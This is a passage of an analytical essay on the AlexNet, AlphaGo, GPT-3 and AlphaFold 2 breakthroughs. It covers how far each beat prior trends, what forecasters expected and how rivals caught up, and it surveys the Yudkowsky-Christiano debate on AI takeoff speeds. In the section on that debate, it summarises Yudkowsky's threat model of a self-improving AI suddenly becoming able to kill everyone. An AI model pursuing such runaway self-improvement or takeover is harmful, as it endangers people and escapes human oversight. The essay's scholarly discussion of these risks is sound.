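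In the third row, expert accuracy means a GDT_TS of 95 for proteins and the trained person's 5.1% error for ImageNet. AlphaFold 2 closed 28.1 of the 36.1 points between the 2018 score and 95. If AlexNet had closed the same share of the gap between 25.8% and 5.1%, its error would have been 9.7%. The last row uses AlphaFold 2's median score over all targets, which was above the 90 that Moult considers competitive with experiment.

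With a jump as large as AlphaFold 2's, AlexNet would therefore have reached 2014 or 2015 levels of ImageNet accuracy in 2012, two or three years early rather than eight. To match AlphaFold 2's reduction in error, it would have had to make half as many mistakes as it did. AlQuraishi was right that AlphaFold 2 was the larger advance, but he exaggerated the difference.

The exaggeration is smaller in percentage points, because most of the progress on ImageNet after 2012 came by 2015. The error fell by 15.1 points between 2012 and 2020, including 12.8 points by 2015. AI Impacts also found that progress slowed after 2015.

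The eight years in AlQuraishi's comparison match the size of his own surprise better than they match the scores, because his unwritten forecast was perhaps seven to nine years too late. His written forecast was only two years too late, which is much closer to the equal jumps in the table.

"Incremental" also describes AlexNet poorly, given how fast each field was already moving. On the logarithm of the error, AlexNet's step was 5.1 times as large as the one in the previous ImageNet contest, while AlphaFold 2's was 3.0 times as large as the one in the previous CASP. On the raw error the ratios were 3.9 and 1.5, and on the reciprocal of the error the two ratios were about equal. AlphaFold 2 went further, but AlexNet changed its field's pace more sharply on two of the three scales. This doesn't show in the trend leads because CASP takes place every two years, so each of its steps counts for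 twice as many years as an ImageNet step.

### Expectations at three distances

The winning team, rival teams and forecasters outside the field had very different information. The table gives the best evidence for each group and marks it as either a record made before the result or a later recollection.

| System | Winning team | Rivals in the field | Outside forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Expected more data to help (recalled) | Worked on hand-designed features (their contest entries) and doubted that labelled examples would be enough (recalled by the winners) | None known |
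| AlphaGo | Knew of the win over Fan Hui in October 2015, but left no known forecast for Lee Sedol | Maybe ten years to beat the best humans (recorded, 2014) | A 20% or 30% chance of beating a professional in 2016, then a 64% or 65% chance of beating Lee (recorded) |
| GPT-3 | A formula for the loss (recorded, January 2020) | Scaling up "is not the path forward" (recorded, without a number) | Between 100 billion and a trillion parameters in 2020 (recorded, March 2019) |
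| AlphaFold 2 | No known forecast, but the program could estimate its own errors | An average score of about 85 by 2022 (recorded, 2018), and most targets above 90 only in the late 2020s (recalled) | None known |

The winning teams had the least reason to be surprised because they saw their own results first. DeepMind knew about AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui for 110 days before announcing it. But a team that was confident shortly before an announcement may not have expected success when it began the work. There is little evidence of what the teams thought at the start, and most of it comes from their own later accounts.

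OpenAI is the exception. Four months before GPT-3, its researchers published a formula that gave a numerical prediction of a model's loss from its computing budget. With GPT-3's budget, rivals could have predicted its loss almost as well as OpenAI did. Insiders therefore had less of an advantage in predicting GPT-3's loss than in predicting AlphaGo's strength, which DeepMind kept secret. But outsiders did not know how much OpenAI planned to spend.

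Among the rivals, Coulom's estimate was about eight years too late and AlQuraishi's written forecast was two years too late. These errors do not prove that Coulom was the worse forecaster, because he gave a reluctant guess, while AlQuraishi had extended a trend in a long analysis. AlexNet's rivals left no predicted dates or scores to compare.

The outsiders did not do clearly worse than the specialists. Bostrom, a philosopher, gave the same date for Go as Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs. For GPT-3, an anonymous forum member came closer than the specialists who had dismissed scale in print. Two examples are only weak support for outside forecasters, and there is nothing to compare for AlexNet and AlphaFold 2.

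AlQuraishi's two forecasts show how much the source of the evidence can matter. Judging only by his recollection, AlphaFold 2 would seem to have come most of a decade earlier than the field expected, rather than the two years implied by his 2018 post. The forecasts concern different levels of accuracy, so both may be honest and correct. What AlexNet's rivals expected is known mainly from recollection, and a written forecast from one of them might have made that surprise look smaller too.

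### How quickly other researchers caught up

The four cases give little evidence that bigger jumps make rivals work faster. Rivals matched AlphaFold 2 fastest and GPT-3 slowest, and over the whole record AlphaFold 2 also had the largest trend lead and GPT-3 the smallest. At the recent pace, however, AlphaFold 2's lead was only third or joint second. Two unrelated rankings of four cases would agree completely one time in 24, and partial matches would be more common.

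The size of the jump may have had more effect on whether specialists accepted the result. AlQuraishi wrote in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that the people whose research AlphaFold 2 threatened most were the most united about its importance. On Twitter, reactions were more mixed among people further from the field. Some veteran vision researchers doubted AlexNet at first, and many early comments on GPT-3 were dismissive. AlphaFold 2's rivals had much less reason to doubt, because on some targets it scored nearly 90 while the next best prediction was no better than random.

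Once researchers had accepted a result, how easily they could copy it seems to have mattered more than how large it was. AlexNet needed only cheap hardware, and the team released much of the code needed to reproduce it. Russakovsky and colleagues list 18 teams in the main task of the 2013 contest, compared with six in 2012. Nine of the 18 had an error below 16.4%, though one, at 16.1%, was within the margin of error. Oxford cut its error from 27.0% to 15.2% in a year, and Amsterdam from 29.6% to 14.3%. The Tokyo group, second in 2012, improved only to 24.4%. Some of these teams may have matched AlexNet months earlier, since they had to wait for the next contest to show it.

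Public software made copying easier still. In 2014 the Oxford team used Caffe, a free package for convolutional networks, to build the network that won the task of locating an object in a picture. That year 36 teams entered the whole contest, up from 24 in 2013. Part of the growth since 2012 came from a new task, object detection, so not all of it was due to AlexNet.

Released code is not essential, however. Baker's group developed RoseTTAFold before DeepMind had published AlphaFold 2's code. The group could work from an outline of the method partly because academic researchers already had many of its components. AlQuraishi had built one of the first two programs in which every step from sequence to structure was trained together. His group had also spent two years on networks that treat a molecule the same way however it is rotated, and he found it "a bit painful to get scooped" when DeepMind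 used a similar idea. He described trRosetta, an earlier program from Baker's group, as very similar to the first AlphaFold.

With GPT-3, by contrast, any rival could read how to build such a model, but most lacked the money. A GPU-day is the work that one graphics processor does in a day. Training took about 12 GPU-days for AlexNet, 1,500 for AlphaGo and perhaps 2,000 to 4,000 for AlphaFold 2. GPT-3 took about 120,000, assuming a processor in 2020 carried out 30 trillion calculations a second. Processors also became faster over these years, so the real increase in computation was larger.

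This order matches how long rivals took to catch up, except for AlphaFold 2, which they matched sooner than its cost would suggest. Rivals' success was also measured differently. RoseTTAFold's makers reported its accuracy themselves, AlexNet's rivals had to prove theirs in a contest, and no rival ever played AlphaGo in an official match. Differences of a few months between AlexNet, AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 are therefore not reliable evidence for any explanation, but the longer time rivals took to match GPT-3 fits its much higher cost.

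### Why the outside response did not follow the same order

The press, governments and the public did not respond to the four systems in the same order as researchers did. AlphaGo made news within a day although few people could copy it, while AlexNet, the easiest to copy, got almost no press coverage at the time. AlphaGo's lead over the previous trend was longer than AlexNet's, which may explain part of the difference. But AlphaFold 2 also made news the same day, and its lead, measured at the recent pace of progress, was not longer than AlexNet's using either raw scores or their logarithms.

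AlphaGo and GPT-3 are the most useful comparison for separating the explanations. AlphaGo could only play Go, and DeepMind did not release it. But DeepMind gave the public a match against a famous champion, on a fixed date and for a million-dollar prize, and people could understand the result without technical knowledge. OpenAI published GPT-3's results in a long paper full of test scores, without a press campaign, and then gave access only to selected users. GPT-3 could do far more things that might interest a newspaper reader, but most readers had no easy way to see them.

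AlphaGo's history supports this explanation, since its win over Fan Hui drew no outside response until DeepMind announced it. GPT-3's history is harder to interpret because OpenAI had improved the model by the time ChatGPT appeared. We cannot tell how popular the 2020 version would have been with a web page as simple as ChatGPT's.

AlphaFold 2 drew a fast response without an event that people could watch. Most readers could not have judged a GDT_TS of 92.4, but they could understand the claim that a computer had solved a fifty-year-old problem. The CASP organisers made that claim independently of DeepMind, which made it more credible. The newsletter Dynamically Typed describes a polished video from DeepMind, features in Nature and the New York Times, and praise from competing organisations. Two of the people it names had contributed to the 2012 breakthrough. Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI had helped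 build AlexNet, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford had helped create ImageNet.

DeepMind was partly responsible for the publicity its results received. AlQuraishi observed in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that the company had accompanied all its major projects with "massive media blitzes" and preferred problems with a clear measure of success. Such problems are easier to explain to outsiders because they produce a score or a winner. Both habits may also make DeepMind's results seem more surprising than equally large advances by quieter teams. But publicity cannot be the whole explanation, since ChatGPT spread far beyond what even OpenAI had expected.

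The audiences also reacted differently. People could watch AlphaGo and governments could announce funding, but hardly anyone could use the program. Biologists could use AlphaFold 2's predictions in their own work. In an informal Twitter poll by AlQuraishi, about 80% of the biologists who answered were pretty or very excited about its accuracy, and about 10% were unimpressed. ChatGPT's visitors could try it on whatever they were doing that day, so their response did not depend on journalists or experts explaining why it mattered.

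## Do AI surprises share a pattern?

If sudden advances in AI have something in common, forecasters could watch for it before the next one. The four systems suggest at least four candidates:

- A well-funded team takes up a problem on which others had spent little.
- A general method that learns from data replaces methods that people had designed by hand.
- A precursor, meaning a related system that shows the promise of the approach, appears one to four years earlier.
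- Some measured quantity improves smoothly but passes a threshold that people care about.

The table gives a rough judgement of how well each candidate fits:

| Pattern | AlexNet | AlphaGo | GPT-3 | AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New money for a neglected problem | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| A learned method replaces hand-built ones | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| A precursor one to four years earlier | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
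| Smooth progress crosses a threshold | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |

### New money and learned methods

AlphaGo is the clearest example of a surprise that came from new money entering a field. Individuals and very small teams built its rivals, while DeepMind had a large team and far more hardware. AlexNet is the opposite, since three people with two graphics cards beat established laboratories. GPT-3 falls in between. Large companies were already building language models, but OpenAI spent enough to make one ten times as big as any of theirs.

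DeepMind's arrival in protein research explains the first AlphaFold's gains better than the second's. AlQuraishi pointed out in 2018 that a rich company can enter a field only once, yet the gain on the hardest proteins was even larger in 2020 than in 2018. The main change between the two contests was AlphaFold's design.

AlexNet is the only one of the four in which a learned method simply replaced hand-built ones. AlphaGo kept the tree search that programmers had designed and used networks to guide it, and it was much weaker without the networks. GPT-3 replaced GPT-2, a smaller version of the same model. AlphaFold 2 replaced an earlier program that already relied on deep learning, and its designers built in a good deal of knowledge about proteins.

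Learned methods can also enter a field without a sudden jump in performance. In the 2013 ImageNet object detection contest, a convolutional network did about as well as an entry with hand-designed features. A forecaster who knew only that networks would be applied to object detection could not have predicted whether they would win by a wide margin or narrowly lose.

### Precursors and thresholds

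All four systems had precursors. DanNet won image recognition contests a year before AlexNet. Thirteen months before DeepMind announced AlphaGo's first win, two papers showed that neural networks could choose good Go moves. GPT-2 came 15 months before GPT-3. AlphaFold 2 came two years after the first AlphaFold and four years after Jinbo Xu's paper on deep learning for proteins.

This is weaker evidence for a pattern than it seems, because people can find a forerunner for almost any success once they know what to look for. To use precursors as a warning, a forecaster would also have to count the promising results that led nowhere. Some precursors, such as DeepMind's coronavirus protein models of 2020, are hard to recognise even when other researchers can examine them. A gap of one to four years is also too wide to help much in predicting when the next advance will come.

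GPT-3 fits the threshold pattern best. Its loss stayed close to the curve that OpenAI had published, but it was far better at three-digit addition than the next largest model. Go has an obvious threshold too, because most people cared more about whether a program could beat a champion than about its rating. AlphaFold 2's predictions became accurate enough to compete with experiments. But Go ratings and the accuracy of protein structure predictions also rose abruptly, so in these two cases the threshold better explains why people paid attention than why the jumps were so large.

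AlexNet's error rate did not pass any special level. Neural networks may still have improved for years before overtaking hand-designed features, since a list of winning scores would not show them until they took the lead. But if networks had entered the contest every year, they would probably have taken the lead by a small margin. AlexNet won by ten points, which suggests that nobody had seriously tried a neural network on this contest before.

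### The dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about the roles of new money and thresholds in AI surprises. Christiano argues that leaps happen where people had spent little, so they should shrink as investment grows. Yudkowsky argues that leaps such as AlphaGo show that trend lines can leave out what matters.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this, starting from an essay Christiano wrote three years earlier. The essay predicted that AI would speed up the world economy in stages, with output doubling over a four-year period (about 19% growth a year) before it first doubled in a single year. Yudkowsky expects economic growth to stay roughly normal until an AI suddenly becomes powerful enough to kill everyone.

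Christiano argues that when a technology is valuable, companies spend heavily on it and make the easy improvements first, which leaves few large gains for a newcomer. In a neglected field, the easy improvements are still there, and a big team can make many of them at once.

A sudden improvement is easier to buy in a field where little is already being spent. Suppose every tenfold increase in spending on a game program adds 200 Elo points. If the best program comes from one person with $100,000, a company can gain 400 points in one step by spending $10 million. If the industry already spends $10 billion, the same step would cost $1 trillion. By the same reasoning, Christiano said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

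Christiano therefore saw AlphaGo as the normal result of a large laboratory taking over a problem from individual programmers, and he said the jump was still only "a few years". The longer record of Go programs supports him, since AlphaGo was around five years ahead of that trend. It was nearly sixteen years ahead if one counts only the slow progress just before it. Christiano later called AlphaGo "very unsurprising" and said that GPT-3 was much closer to his expectations than to Yudkowsky's.

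Yudkowsky thinks a small change in a design can make an enormous difference to what it does. One of his examples is a nuclear reactor, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. If every 1,000 neutrons produce 999 new ones, the reaction dies out, and if they produce 1,001, it keeps growing. After 10,000 generations, the first reaction has shrunk to about 1/22,000 of its original size and the second has grown about 22,000-fold. Yudkowsky expects something similar when AI systems improve themselves. Below a certain level, their improvements would gradually stop, and slightly above it, each improvement would lead to more.

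He used AlphaGo to argue that gradual progress in technology does not guarantee gradual progress in results. By his account, AlphaGo contained very little that was new compared with earlier AI systems, yet it broke the trend in Go. AlphaFold 2 combined many ideas found separately in other work, but he thought only DeepMind knew how to build something so complicated from them. He also saw many abilities "click" at once between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

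Yudkowsky's most damaging objection to Christiano is that whether a field looks neglected depends on how broadly it is defined. In 2015, companies were spending billions on better software, but no other team of about 15 people with a large company's hardware was building a Go program like AlphaGo. After any leap, someone can define the problem narrowly enough to make it look neglected. Christiano's explanation can therefore predict leaps only if people define the field and measure spending on it beforehand.

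AlphaFold 2 is a difficult case for Christiano because about a hundred groups had entered the 2020 contest and DeepMind had already been working on the problem for four years. When Yudkowsky raised it, Christiano said he did not know how many people worked on protein structure or what the program was good for, but guessed that its value was small. He said that research worth far more than it cost would surprise him, but that even a tenfold return would not if someone had selected the case for its success.

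Christiano's best reply to Yudkowsky is that Yudkowsky's position rules out very little. When they discussed Codex, an OpenAI model that writes computer programs, Christiano expected its value to grow steadily. He said that someone who thought anything could happen ought to be surprised each time something ordinary happened. Yudkowsky agreed that he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it improved massively in two and programmers everywhere adopted it. Christiano later said that anyone who wants to claim that events have proved them right must say beforehand what they expect.

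Yudkowsky complained in turn that Christiano had not published a forecast of GPT-3 either. He gave more credit to Dario Amodei, one of GPT-3's developers, who had predicted the success of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes another exchange, about how GPT-3 fit the trend. Matthew Barnett pointed out that the GPT models had mostly continued the earlier trend in perplexity on the Penn Treebank. Gwern replied that each method improves slowly, then quickly, and then levels off, so a trend continues only if somebody finds the next method in time. In Go, programs that used tree search without neural networks had levelled off and still could not match human champions.

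Gwern's point makes the inventors more important, but progress is no less predictable as long as new methods keep arriving. Yudkowsky's objection, that a perplexity chart does not show what a model will be able to do, is harder to answer. Christiano offered to predict other things instead, such as how many jobs AI does or how much people pay for it. If Yudkowsky thought these were also the wrong measures, Christiano wanted him to name better ones.

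### Predictions for heavily funded AI

Christiano expected well-funded AI to improve in many small steps. Bad coding assistants would come first, then slightly better ones, until they made programming much faster. Eventually AI would double the overall pace of AI research. The pace might double again after six months, and again three months after that.

Yudkowsky thought the decisive system might be a strange prototype, outside the main areas of investment, whose earlier versions had earned little money. Until such a system appeared, he, like Christiano, was inclined to forecast the near future by extending straight lines. Astral Codex Ten remarks that the futures the two men predicted therefore look the same until the disaster. Christiano was also uncertain of his view, and gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

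They eventually found one forecast they disagreed on, the chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano first put it below 4%. He then read ten years of problems and imagined a very impressive program attempting them. He thought a gold medal was unlikely in four of the ten contests, difficult but possible in another four, and easier to imagine in the other two. He raised his forecast to 8%, about the same as the Metaculus forecast at the time. Yudkowsky said at least 16%.

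AI reached gold-medal performance in July 2025. Yudkowsky had given this at least twice the probability Christiano had, so someone who had trusted their forecasts equally should now favour Yudkowsky's by about two to one. This is modest evidence from one question, and both men had thought the result unlikely. Yudkowsky also did better on this question than the experts and superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament.

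The question was a poor test of Christiano's theory because the problem was not heavily funded. He had pointed out that programs for proving theorems had attracted little investment, that developers could increase the computing power by several orders of magnitude, and that there was hardly any trend to extend. His theory therefore allowed for a leap, and his mistake was to underestimate how far the extra effort would take the field.

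Some later evidence fits Christiano's description of gradual change. During 2025, the best score on the software test SWE-bench Verified rose by less than forecasters expected. METR's uncertain estimate is that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as before, largely because of help from AI. This resembles the stage at which Christiano thought AI would double the pace of research.

Neither result refutes Yudkowsky, who also expected ordinary trends to continue for a while. When he and Christiano discussed a doubling in the pace of research, Yudkowsky asked what would count as a doubling. He objected that events could meet Christiano's conditions in many ways without leading to the gradual takeoff Christiano expected.

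Scores on some new benchmarks have risen very fast despite heavy investment in AI. Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, for example, rose steeply between March and September 2026, even if the scoring formula exaggerates the rise. Christiano's argument depends heavily on how a field is defined, because AI as a whole was heavily funded, while games of this kind were a new target.

### How often other technologies have jumped

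Much of the dispute is about the reference class, the past events considered comparable to AI. Astral Codex Ten calls this "reference class tennis". Yudkowsky prefers comparisons with nuclear weapons, Bitcoin, the Wright brothers' aeroplane, AlphaGo and AlphaFold. Christiano prefers the Industrial Revolution, chess programs, computers, ships and the growth of the world economy. Each can find plenty of examples, and some fit both views. For example, AI Impacts found seventeen jumps in the size of Royal Navy warships equal to ten or more years of progress on linear or exponential trends, but none on a hyperbolic trend.

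AI Impacts' more systematic collection covers 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Twenty trends had at least one substantial discontinuity (a jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate), and fifteen had a large one (a hundred years or more). Many of the large ones came from sparse or irregular records, and only ten events produced large, robust discontinuities.

The 53% figure probably overstates the share of technologies that progress in jumps, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain discontinuities and offered a reward for suggestions. AI Impacts calls the figure a loose upper bound. It is loose partly because the researchers studied some trends for only a limited period and may have missed jumps at other times.

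The sample is better evidence that large jumps exist than of how often to expect one. It also shows that rare jumps can matter a great deal. On average, only 1.4% of new data points in a trend were large, robust discontinuities, but these accounted for 14% of the total progress. Someone who never predicted such a jump would almost always have been right, but would have missed that 14%.

The collection also offers some support for Christiano. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about human evolution. Human brains resemble those of chimpanzees, but humans have had a vastly greater effect on the world. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a small improvement in a mind can bring a huge increase in ability. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to build technology, so that ability could rise suddenly once it became useful. AI companies try to make useful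 systems from the start, so the usefulness of those systems should improve more gradually.

If Christiano is right, jumps should be rarer in the quantities that people are mainly trying to improve. AI Impacts separated incidental features of products, such as the size of a ship, from measures close to a product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton one person can clean in a day:

| Type of trend | Trends examined | With a substantial discontinuity | With a large discontinuity |
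|---|---|---|---|
| Features of products | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| Performance of products | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Technical features | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| All others | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The difference between features and performance is in the direction Christiano would expect. But there were only six performance trends, and the researchers had to judge which category each trend belonged to. Several of the 38 trends also overlap because they measure the heights of buildings and other structures in slightly different ways.

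Two of the 38 trends concern AI. One is AlexNet's effect on image recognition, and the other is the rating of the best chess program, which had no discontinuity of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. Two trends are too few to show that AI progress is smoother than progress in other technologies. If AI trends jumped as often as the other 36, there would be about a 20% chance of finding no jump in either.

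Several of AI Impacts' discontinuities marked the start of faster progress. The aeroplane speed record rose by 16 miles per hour a year before the Fairey Delta 2 broke it in 1956, and by 129 a year afterwards. The maximum temperature at which materials conduct electricity without resistance rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a discovery in 1987, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. AlexNet and AlphaGo were similar, since much of the departure from the old trend came after the famous result. A change in the rate of progress may therefore matter more to a forecaster than the size of the initial jump.

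### How people chose the cases

People usually discuss AlexNet, AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 together because they remember all four as leaps. Studying them can show what leaps have in common, but not how often the same conditions fail to produce one. Suppose 40 well-funded teams apply learned methods to 40 neglected problems, and four make sudden advances. All four successes would fit the patterns, but someone who studied only those four could not tell whether the conditions lead to a leap 10% of the time or every time.

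Self-driving cars came later than predicted. In September 2012, the month the ImageNet contest closed, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In their 2021 discussion, four years after that deadline, Yudkowsky and Christiano still treated widespread use as something for the future, and Christiano described Waymo's taxi service as a pilot.

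Yet self-driving cars had much in common with the famous breakthroughs. A rich company was working on the problem, and trained neural networks were replacing hand-designed vision programs. They even had a precursor in 2011, when a network recognised German traffic signs more accurately than people did. Someone relying on these patterns in 2012 might well have believed Brin.

A threshold may explain part of the delay. A car that handles 99% of journeys safely still needs a driver, so it can improve for years without becoming a driverless taxi. Smooth progress can therefore surprise people by reaching a threshold late as well as early, if they have misjudged how high it is. Regulation may be another cause of the delay. Yudkowsky thought the technology of 2021 could have earned $10 billion a year if people had built new cities around it.

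Leaving out advances that came later than expected also biases any estimate of how wrong forecasters usually are. People remember these four systems partly because they seemed early, so the average amount by which they beat the trend is weak evidence about the average AI project. Forecasting questions about benchmarks are better for this purpose because forecasters choose them before knowing the results, although the questions have their own biases.

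The four cases are also not independent. AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 come from DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever co-wrote the AlexNet, AlphaGo and GPT-3 papers. Methods spread between the projects too. AlphaGo and the first AlphaFold used convolutional networks, as AlexNet had, and AlphaFold 2 used attention, as GPT-3 did.

This especially weakens the evidence for new money. AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 fit that pattern better than AlexNet or GPT-3, but a single company chose both problems and paid for both teams, so the two results may reflect how DeepMind works more than how AI research works in general. The evidence for learned methods has a similar weakness. If deep learning was one advance that reached image recognition, Go, language and proteins in different years, its four successes are closer to one observation than to four.
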